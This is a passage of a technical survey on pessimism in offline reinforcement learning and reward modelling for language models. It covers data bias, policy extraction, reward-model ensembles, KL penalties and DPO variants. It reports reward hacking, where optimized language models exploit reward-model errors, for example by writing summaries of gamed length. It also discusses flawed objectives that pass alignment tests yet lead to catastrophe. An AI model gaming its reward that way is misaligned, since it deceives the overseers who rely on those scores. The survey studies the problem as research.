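The proof covers every reward function that matches the labels on the data and stays above some floor elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm has low regret under all of these functions, and stronger pessimism allows a lower floor. One of them gives a large penalty for every step outside the data's support, so a policy with low regret under that function cannot leave the support often. Li and colleagues verify the low-regret property for ATAC, PSPI and several methods that learn a model of the environment. They do not verify it for IQL or CQL, the two algorithms that were least robust to wrong rewards.

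### Positive data bias

Staying within the data produces good behavior only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues call this condition positive data bias. They measure it by considering all policies that approximately solve the constrained problem for any of the wrong rewards under consideration, and picking the one that does worst by the true reward. The less it loses compared with the best policy, the stronger the bias. If it loses nothing, the bias is infinite.

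An optimal expert's data have infinite positive bias, because a policy can stay within the data only by acting as the expert did. Positive bias can also come from what Li and colleagues call length bias, which arises when longer episodes are also better. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so in most of their datasets the long episodes are the successful ones. Medium-replay data weaken this link because they contain many ways of staying upright, some of them slow. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality.

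Positive bias is therefore different from high data quality. Hopper's medium data come from a mediocre policy but still have a strong positive bias. If an expert occasionally takes a terrible action, that action enters the data's support and removes the bias, even though a policy cloned from the data would do well.

Li and colleagues propose a rough estimate:

bias = best possible return / (best possible return − lowest return among agents trained on the three wrong rewards)

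Using normalized scores and a best possible score of 100, the estimate from ATAC's results is about 11.8 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. They recommend that researchers train agents on wrong rewards as a control, since otherwise researchers can conclude from a benchmark that an algorithm maximized returns when it only stayed inside a favorable dataset.

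The theory leads to a property Li and colleagues call double robustness. If the data cover the best policy, a pessimistic agent can get close to it when either the rewards are correct or the data have a positive bias. But they also warn that when the data are biased against what the user wants, even correct rewards do not produce the right behavior.

A small change to the delivery robot's log can make the robot wander even though every recorded reward is correct. If the recording software switches off when a robot docks, and the log has no record that the robot can stay there, docking leads to 20 uncovered steps and an estimate of about −20, against −10 for wandering. Li and colleagues had to avoid this problem in Meta-World, so they modified the tasks to end, and to be marked as ended, when the arm succeeds. In the original version, successes and failures all last 500 steps, and the positive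 bias generally disappears.

Social biases in data can persist in the same way. Suppose a hospital's records show that doctors never offered a certain treatment to one group of patients. A pessimistic agent trained on those records would keep withholding it from them, and relabeling the recorded outcomes would not help, since the records contain no outcomes from giving them the treatment.

The bias can also be useful. Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from a benchmark for safe control, deleted every transition that incurred a safety cost, and ran ATAC unchanged on the remaining data. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks. Specialized safety methods did so on only 7, even when the best one was chosen separately for each task. However, on the four tasks that involve moving in circles, ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary,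 and each is an average over only three runs.

### When a value function beats cloning

On an optimal expert's data, a high score is no evidence that the value function helped, since cloning can do as well. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when it should help. They assume that no episode can return more than 1, as in tasks that an agent either completes or fails. Let S be the number of states, N the number of recorded transitions and H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective length of the task. C is the concentrability coefficient of the best policy, which equals 1 if that policy produced the data. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

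cloning's loss ≤ (C − 1) H / 2 + S H / N

pessimistic RL's loss ≤ √(C S H / N) + C S H / N

With 100 states and an effective length of 100, the bounds are:

| C | Transitions | Cloning | Pessimistic RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 1 million | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 100 million | 0.50 | 0.01 |

If the data come from the best policy, cloning has the better bound. Kumar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then improve on a worst-case loss of S H / N, because all the remaining loss comes from states missing from the data, where any method has to guess. But even a slight mismatch between the data and the best policy adds a term to cloning's bound that more data cannot remove. Such a mismatch is normal, because human experts make mistakes and robots start work in places where nobody recorded them.

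These are upper bounds for tables of values, so they cannot determine which method does better on a given task. Kumar and colleagues identify two features that favor RL even on near-expert data. One is a sparse reward, such as a single signal for success. The other is a small number of critical states, where the agent has to do what the expert did. A robot crossing an open room can take many paths, but it has to steer accurately through the door.

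They also show that on long tasks, RL trained on sufficiently noisy data can beat cloning trained on the same amount of expert data. Experiments with grid worlds, robot arms, mazes and Atari games supported the analysis when the researchers tuned the RL methods carefully. Together with the wrong-reward results, this means that noisy, varied data help an agent with the right reward but can hurt one with the wrong reward. The variety gives the value function something to compare, but also gives the agent more ways to survive while doing the wrong thing.

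### Getting a policy out of the critic

Even with correct rewards and a good critic, the agent still has to turn the critic's scores into a policy. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, asked which stage limits performance most. They used methods that finish training the critic before training the policy, so they could vary the amount of data for each stage separately. They ran 15,488 experiments across eight environments.

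They trained critics with IQL, with SARSA, and with contrastive RL, which estimates how likely a recorded action is to lead to a given goal. They then extracted policies in three ways:

- weighted cloning, as in IQL;
- DDPG+BC, which is much like the actor's training in TD3+BC;
- sampling, which takes the highest-scoring of several actions from a clone.

The table gives some of the scores, averaged over all the amounts of data they tried.

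| Task and critic | Weighted cloning | DDPG+BC | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data, SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Kitchen tasks, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot arm controlled from images, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

DDPG+BC matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic, all except the robot arm with the IQL critic. On the walker data, changing the extraction method roughly doubled the score, while changing the critic made almost no difference. In the large maze, however, the SARSA critic led to a score of 0 with every extraction method, because the task is long, the reward is sparse and the recorded behavior is poor.

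Park and colleagues give three reasons why weighted cloning is weak. First, its actions stay within the range of the recorded actions, while DDPG+BC can move somewhat beyond it if the critic's scores keep rising. Second, it wastes data, since a transition with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². When they trained on only 100,000 transitions with strong weighting, the policy overfitted severely. Third, every weight is positive, so a flexible network can lower its loss by memorizing all the recorded actions, good and bad, which amounts to plain cloning.

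Some of what looks like excessive pessimism may therefore come from a poor method of extracting the policy. But the study does not show that value errors are unimportant. None of its three critics evaluates an unrecorded action during training, so extrapolation error never enters their targets, and DDPG+BC keeps a cloning term that stops the policy from following the critic's slope too far. In these results, with such safeguards in place, using the critic better often helps more than making it more accurate. The results apply only to continuous actions, and Park and colleagues tuned the extraction setting for every combination of data sizes in the simulator.

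### States that the data do not contain

In the same study, Park and colleagues tested how well policies perform in unfamiliar states. They trained IQL agents offline on six D4RL tasks, then continued training them online. Throughout, they measured how far each policy's actions were from a strong expert's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy itself reached.

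In many of the environments, online training reduced the policy's error only in the states it reached itself. Its error on the recorded states, including the held-out ones, often didn't change at all. The error in the policy's own states was also the best predictor of its score. Park and colleagues conclude that offline RL may already be very good at choosing actions in states like those in the data, and that performance often depends on what happens in other states. The error measures how much a policy differs from an expert, so it can be high for a policy that is equally good, but they found that it correlated strongly with performance.

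In theory, the survival instinct should keep an agent out of unfamiliar states, but these agents evidently reached them. This is consistent with the weaker evidence for IQL in the wrong-reward experiments. Pessimism about actions in recorded states does not guarantee the long-run caution that the theory describes.

One remedy is broader data. When Park and colleagues added noise to an expert's actions during collection, performance generally improved, although the recorded actions were worse. Another is to keep improving the policy while it acts. Their simplest version changes each action just before the agent takes it:

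new action = action + β × (slope of Q with respect to the action)

The critic stays fixed, and β sets the size of the step. This method outperformed plain IQL in many tasks, often by a wide margin. A second version, which keeps updating the policy's weights on the states it visits, brought similar gains. These gains would be hard to explain if the critic were useless outside the data, because the agent was following it in states that the policy handled badly. In these tasks, at least, the critic contained useful information that the policy had not learned.

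### The structure of pessimism

In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) study agents that train in some environments and then have to act in new ones. They argue that how well pessimistic agents generalize depends more on the pattern of the penalties than on their size, so milder pessimism may not fix poor generalization.

Their test uses a simulated two-jointed arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle and whose hand has to reach the center. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, a quarter turn apart, and is tested with it in other positions. Rotating the whole scene changes neither the best torques nor the true values. A pessimistic value function can underestimate rotated versions of a state equally, which preserves this symmetry, or by different amounts, which breaks it.

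Weltevrede and colleagues isolated the effect by training networks to reproduce hand-constructed pessimistic values. The table gives average returns in the test positions, where the best possible return is about 1.

| Largest underestimate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric pessimism | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric pessimism | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Symmetric pessimism did no harm, even when the underestimates were ten times the best return. Asymmetric pessimism did more harm as it grew. At the largest setting it failed even in the training positions, with a return of 0.51, so poor generalization was not the only cause.

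They prove a matching result for infinitely wide networks. If the pessimism is symmetric and the best action's value stays far enough above the others, the policy is optimal in the new environments with high probability, however large the underestimates are. They also prove that in some problems, a mildly pessimistic but asymmetric value function is certain to be suboptimal in the new environments, while a far more pessimistic symmetric one is optimal.

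Penalties that shrink as evidence accumulates can lead to mistakes in new environments. Suppose a delivery robot's log covers an eastward corridor thousands of times and an identical northward corridor ten times. A count-based penalty is larger in the northward corridor, which is sensible if the robot will work only in those two corridors. But a network trained on the penalized values may learn that direction matters and make the same mistake in a new building.

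Weltevrede and colleagues then trained ordinary IQL agents on data from a single shoulder position. With expert data, the agents averaged 0.49 in the test. Adding rotated copies of the data raised this to 0.94, and training the policy to give the same output for original and rotated states raised it to 0.98. The two methods differed more with poor data, where the first raised the average from 0.32 to 0.61 and the second raised it to 0.85. CQL behaved similarly. These results come from one simple task with a symmetry that the researchers knew in advance, and few real tasks have such a clear symmetry.

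### Shortening the horizon

The critic matters most when a task is long. Results on the large maze in the 2024 study suggested this, and Park and colleagues investigated it in 2025 with datasets of up to a billion transitions. They tested whether shortening the horizon, in two senses of the word, would help.

The value horizon is the number of bootstrapping steps between a reward and the states that lead to it. Multi-step targets, like those in the combination-lock test, shorten it. With the same network size and no other changes, these targets made a method that combines soft actor-critic with a behavioral cloning term scale much better on many of the tasks. Unseen actions could do little harm in these tasks, so the gain came mainly from reducing errors that accumulate through bootstrapping.

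The policy horizon problem is that choosing an action for a distant goal can be hard even with perfect values. Splitting the policy into one network that picks a nearby subgoal and another that picks the actions to reach it makes each choice simpler. This helped on a different set of tasks, and on the hardest one, moving eight cubes, it was difficult to score above zero without the split.

Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons:

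1. A cloned high-level policy proposes several subgoals, each of which resembles a state that recorded robots reached a fixed number of steps later.
2. A critic trained with SARSA on jumps of that length scores the subgoals, and the agent takes the best one.
3. A cloned low-level policy picks the actions that lead there.

SHARSA still has a behavior constraint, because it chooses only among subgoals that resemble the data. A variant that also uses a critic to choose the low-level actions was the only method with nontrivial success on all four tasks. No method mastered all four, and more data sometimes did not raise the score.

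Longer targets share the bias of Peng's Q(λ) towards the recorded behavior. If a robot took the correct turn and then wandered for 60 steps, a 64-step target undervalues the turn. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes short stretches of the data are close to optimal. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic environments with unlimited data. For example, two routes might yield the same rewards for the first ten steps, while only one reaches the dock at step 20. An objective that compares only the first ten steps rates the routes equally, however many robots have taken them.

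## The same remedies applied to learned reward models

Much of the damage in long tasks comes from bootstrapping, which reward models don't use. A reward model is a network that gives one score to a whole answer, and developers train a language model to write answers that score highly. The language model can still exploit errors in the scores, and researchers have tried much the same remedies as in offline RL.

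### From human comparisons to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually pick the better of two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this in three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. The result is the reference policy, π_ref.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the developers train a reward model on their choices.
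3. The developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The second step usually assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of answer 1 − score of answer 2)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With scores of 3 and 1, the model predicts that people prefer the first answer 88% of the time, and it predicts the same with scores of 103 and 101. Only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt are meaningful.

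In offline RL terms, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends after one step. That makes it a bandit problem, where picking the action with the highest estimate can do harm even without bootstrapping. The number of answers a language model could write is enormous, and almost none of them appear in the comparisons.

### How quality falls while the score rises

Measuring the harm with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the true quality. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

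They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates *n* answers and returns the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. They call this overoptimization. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, the gold score closely followed

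d (a − b d) for best-of-n, and d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

with constants *a* and *b* that depend on the reward model. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when *d* is 2, which takes about 150 samples. By the time *d* reaches 3, which takes about 22,000 samples, it has dropped to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

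Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial model.

Independent, normally distributed noise would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus such noise, and quality is also normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 above average is then on average 2 above average in quality. Picking higher-scoring answers therefore always improves quality on average, but by less than the score increases, which is the optimizer's curse. Since the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy's errors are more systematic.

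They found no neat rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, no method can improve the average quality by more than

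σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit holds because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The best a policy can do is find the best of those 2*M*, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. With p = 1, the limit is 4.5σ for 10,000 comparisons and 5.8σ for 10 million. The rule also suggests how far to optimize, since *K* should grow in step with the logarithm of *M*.

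Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score fitted √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. A fit to log M reached 0.990, so the data clearly favor very slow growth but do not settle its exact form. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a policy. The theory also leaves out generalization, the ability of a real reward model to score answers that resemble the ones people compared.

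### The KL penalty as a behavior constraint

Each of the three main remedies from offline RL has a counterpart here.

| Offline RL | Reward models |
|---|---|
| Behavior constraint | KL penalty for leaving the reference policy |
| Uncertainty penalty | Several reward models, with a deduction where they disagree |
| Conservative Q-learning | Training the reward model to give low scores to the answers the policy favors |

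The KL penalty is the standard one. The language model maximizes

average score − λ × KL divergence from π_ref

and the best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π(answer) is proportional to π_ref(answer) × exp(score / λ)

Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless answer 0.1% of the time, the reward model wrongly scores it 10, and every other answer scores 3. With λ = 1, the best policy gives the worthless answer 52% of the time. With λ = 2, that falls to 3%, but the policy also responds half as strongly to correct scores.

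Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the scores as evidence. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if every score were correct. So the penalty also preserves variety in the model's output, and the λ that does this well need not be the one that best guards against errors in the scores.

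The KL penalty did poorly as a guard against reward model errors in the 2022 experiments. Gao and colleagues found the same gold score at a given distance from the initial policy with and without the penalty, so it worked like stopping training early. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The KL penalty, like other behavior constraints, can be too strict. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, object that it restricts the probability of every word. Their reward model compresses each answer into an internal representation meant to keep only what predicts human preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were outliers in this representation, far from the supervised model's answers. Miao and colleagues therefore penalize that distance and leave the wording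 free. They prove that this amounts to a pessimistic objective within the representation. The method can only catch exploits that are outliers in the representation.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with five proxies that differed only in the random seed for their final training. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. They also ran a version with 25% of the preference labels flipped, because human judges often disagree.

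With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, taking the lowest score in the ensemble and penalizing variance among its members each prevented overoptimization. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when labels were noisy. The ensembles outperformed single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and by 70% to 75% with noisy ones.

With reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty of λ = 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which lowered quality considerably. Pessimism and the KL penalty therefore worked better together, at least for a language model of 1.4 billion parameters.

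Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) because their reward models shared errors, as critics trained on the same data can. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were nearly equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones, for instance, picked the better summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on summaries and on chat answers.

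Reward models that came from the same pretraining run gave more similar scores, and each overrated the answers the others scored highest. Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed therefore worked better than ensembles like those of Coste and colleagues, which varied only the fine-tuning. But even these ensembles did not prevent some exploits. Summaries were too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too long when it was summary quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the members made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

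The Bradley–Terry model creates a further problem for ensembles. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 12 and 10, and another scores them 1 and 3. The lowest score for both answers is then the second model's, so the first model has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of 0. The scores become roughly 1 and −1 for the first model and −1 and 1 for the second. The lowest score is now −1 for both answers, which reflects the models' disagreement.

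*Critics* in offline RL need no such correction, because recorded rewards fix the level of their values.

Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, even when the members share most of their weights, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. One alternative is to compute the uncertainty from a formula. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume the reward is linear in known features, much as Jin and colleagues did for offline RL, and allow some judges to be more reliable than others. They derive a confidence interval for each answer's reward and have best-of-n return the answer with the highest lower bound. The expected loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

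### One formula for the ensemble rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the average, the lowest score and the variance penalty from a single principle. They treat the reward of an answer as uncertain, with a probability distribution *p*, and imagine an adversary who may replace *p* with a worse distribution *q*. The adversary pays λ times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward of the answer is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

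effective reward = min over q of { average reward under q + λ × KL(q, p) } = −λ log( average of exp(−r/λ) under p )

If *p* is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the adversary's best move is to shift it down by some amount *s* without changing its width. The KL divergence of such a shift is s²/(2σ²), so the total is

μ − s + λ s² / (2σ²)

This is lowest at s = σ²/λ. Substituting that value gives

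effective reward = μ − σ²/λ + σ²/(2λ) = μ − σ²/(2λ)

With λ = 1, an answer with mean 5 and standard deviation 2 has an effective reward of 5 − 4/2 = 3. An answer with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5 has an effective reward of 4 − 0.25/2 = 3.875, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

The variance penalty of Coste and colleagues is this formula with a freely chosen multiplier in place of 1/(2λ). The other two rules are limiting cases of the effective reward. As λ grows, the adversary can change the distribution less, and the effective reward approaches the average. As λ shrinks towards 0, the effective reward approaches the lowest score in the ensemble.

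The normal approximation can be very inaccurate in between. If eight of ten reward models score an answer 5 and the other two score it 0, the mean and variance are both 4.

| λ | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −4.00 |

At λ = 0.25 the approximation falls far below 0, the lowest score any member gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, since five members are too few to estimate anything finer than the variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five.

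The formula uses the same λ for the adversary's cost and for the KL penalty on the policy. This leaves one less setting to tune, but Hahami and colleagues say they tie the two only for simplicity and that they need not be equal. Oddly, tying them means that constraining the policy more tightly also makes the reward less pessimistic. The penalty on the reward also differs from the one in offline RL theory, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation to get a lower bound on the true value. Here the deduction is proportional to the variance, so doubling all the scores quadruples it. The paper is a derivation and does not train a language model, so it explains the form of the existing rules without showing that λ is the right multiplier.

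### Lowering the reward model's own scores

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model, which they then fine-tune to minimize

[ average score of the policy's answers − average score of the reference policy's answers ] + w × prediction loss on the human comparisons

This closely resembles the objective of conservative Q-learning, with the prediction loss in place of the Bellman error. The first part lowers the scores of whatever the policy currently favors, and the second keeps the reward model consistent with the recorded preferences. The policy in the first part is best-of-64 sampling from the supervised model, which needs no retraining when the reward model changes. Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does about as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover, provided the family of reward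 models contains the true reward.

They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with language and reward models of about 1 billion parameters. Another language model judged how often the generated summaries beat ones written by a person. The supervised model they started from won 25.6% of the time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning against each reward model, with and without a KL penalty.

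| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the language model got much worse when trained on the ordinary reward model but did well when trained on the pessimistic one. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward model made the results worse, which suggests that the two together were too pessimistic. These results are good evidence that the fine-tuning removed errors that the policy would otherwise have exploited.

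This is weaker evidence that developers should drop the KL penalty. The best result beat the ordinary combination of reward model and penalty by only 0.6 points, and the policy had to move about twelve times as far from the reference to achieve it. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model it samples from, so the fine-tuning lowered scores only within about that distance. The final policy was well outside that range, where its good result depended on how the reward model generalized. In a direct comparison, its summaries beat those of the other methods between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

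The gain was clearer on a second task, which was to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. The model that labeled the training data also evaluated the final outputs. The method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the best alternative.

### Pessimism without a reward model

That best alternative was direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. Since the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref × exp(score/λ), its probabilities imply the scores:

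score = λ × log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) ) + a constant for the prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the language model directly on the human choices. The constant cancels because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward.

Skipping the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods follow the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not solve the problem.

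Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, add pessimism with an ensemble of policies. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts, trains one DPO policy on each, and gives every answer the lowest probability any policy assigns it. Suppose two policies give three answers the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. If we leave out a correction for each prompt, the lowest values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The combined policy favors the second answer, which is fairly likely under both policies, over the first, which is likely under only one.

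The rescaling would require summing over all possible answers. PEPO avoids this by drawing an answer from one of the policies and accepting it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that answer, divided by the probability given by the policy it was drawn from. In the example, half the draws are accepted. When the policies agree on little, this takes many attempts, so in the larger experiments PEPO applies the rule to each token (a word or part of one) instead of whole answers.

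Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs the data to cover only one good policy, while DPO needs it to cover every policy. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had similar guarantees but required knowledge of the model that wrote the answers in the dataset. This is often unavailable because many preference datasets contain answers from several models, some of them proprietary. The proof for PEPO applies only to problems small enough to store in a table, and it requires a large ensemble. For example, 100 prompts with ten possible answers each and a 5% chance of failure would require 43 policies.

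The experiments used two or three policies on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of prompts on which each method's answer beat the starting model's.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The other two methods are the earlier pessimistic versions of DPO. The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the leads are larger than the noise, but each figure comes from the method's best epoch, which is less informative than the pattern over the whole of training. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and leveled off. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not yield its best version. On the two 7-billion-parameter models, larger ensembles did worse because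 each member had less training data.

Other methods learn a model that compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one. According to *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025), researchers have studied uncertainty much less in these models.

### Can conservative training make later exploitation worse?

Developers often continue training a model against a reward model after an offline stage such as DPO. *Pessimism's Paradox*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, reports that policies that stayed closer to their reference during the offline stage exploited the reward model more in the second stage, although one might expect them to exploit it less.

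They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, using DPO with λ at 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. Then they trained each copy further on the average score of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. To measure damage, they divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and summed the positive differences over training. The damage rose with λ, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

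Sahoo and colleagues report p < 0.05 for the ordering, but three points cannot support that, because chance would produce this ordering one time in six if λ made no difference. They used one task and one family of models, and they report no repeated runs or error bars. They also fitted a curve with three free constants to the three points and estimated an ideal λ of about 1.08, but they acknowledge that such a curve can pass through any three points of this kind.

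The design does not isolate the offline stage either, because the KL penalty in the second stage also increases with λ. The measure of damage is doubtful too. The difference was negative for most of training and fell to about −3 million for the least conservative model. The formula would give a number of that size if the model got no problems right at the start, because it would then divide later accuracy by a constant of about 0.0000001. Since the measure discards negative differences, the least conservative model would then look almost harmless whatever it did.

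According to the proposed explanation, a high λ makes the model's output less varied. But the three models had almost the same entropy after DPO, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative model gained entropy in the second stage. The accompanying proof reaches the opposite conclusion, that entropy rises with λ. The conservative model is also supposed to drift away from the reward models' training data, but its answers were slightly closer to that data. The measurements did support one part of the explanation. The reward models disagreed more about the answers of the more conservative models, with average standard deviations of 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09.

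The result is therefore a hypothesis worth testing with more values of λ, repeated runs and a fixed penalty in the second stage. No one appears to have published a replication or a rebuttal.

There is better evidence for a related worry, that pessimism can hinder later online learning. In Kim and Oh's experiments with CQL, stronger pessimism during offline training led to a larger drop in performance when the agent went online. *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, a researcher's blog post, gives a reason that also applies to language models. Actions outside the data are uncertain, not necessarily bad, and a policy that gives them almost no probability will rarely try them later and learn which ones work. This problem would remain even if the reward model were perfect.

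## What offline RL shows about agents that optimize a learned objective

Critics and reward models are both learned objectives, and agents exploit the errors of both. It is tempting to generalize to any agent that chooses its actions with a trained function, including AI systems far more capable than those in the experiments. The argument would go like this:

1. An agent that takes whatever its learned objective scores highest is selecting partly for errors in the scores.
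2. Those errors are largest where training gave no correction.
3. Stronger search finds more of them.
4. Offline RL cured the problem by penalizing departures from the data.
5. So agents that optimize a learned objective need pessimism, and pessimism will be enough to make them behave as intended.

The evidence for the early steps is much better than for the late ones.

### Selection, coverage and search

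As the regret theorem showed, selection for errors also happens outside reinforcement learning. It guarantees only that the chosen option will, on average, fall short of its score. When errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing options with higher scores still improves quality on average, so real harm requires errors that are more extreme or more systematic.

A lack of corrective feedback causes errors, as the tandem experiments showed, but it is not the only cause. Critics can be badly wrong on long tasks even when the data cover every action. Reward models can also be trained on wrong labels. If the people who compare answers mistake confidence for accuracy, the reward model will overrate confident answers. Collecting more of their comparisons or penalizing unfamiliar answers will not correct this error.

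The best evidence about stronger search comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that true quality fell when they kept optimizing against a proxy reward model. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which a flawed objective can pass a wide class of alignment tests and still lead to catastrophe. This theoretical result proves that such objectives exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce. The natural choice favors simple functions, but it doesn't settle the likelihood, because changing the programming language that defines simplicity can make the probability of any given function as large or small as one likes.

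Pessimistic methods in offline RL kept value estimates under control and often beat behavior cloning, but they did not fully solve the problem of exploited value errors. Some of their success came from a "survival instinct," an incentive to stay within the training data's support, which depends on favorable data and can produce good policies even when the rewards are meaningless.

### Errors of fact and errors of goal

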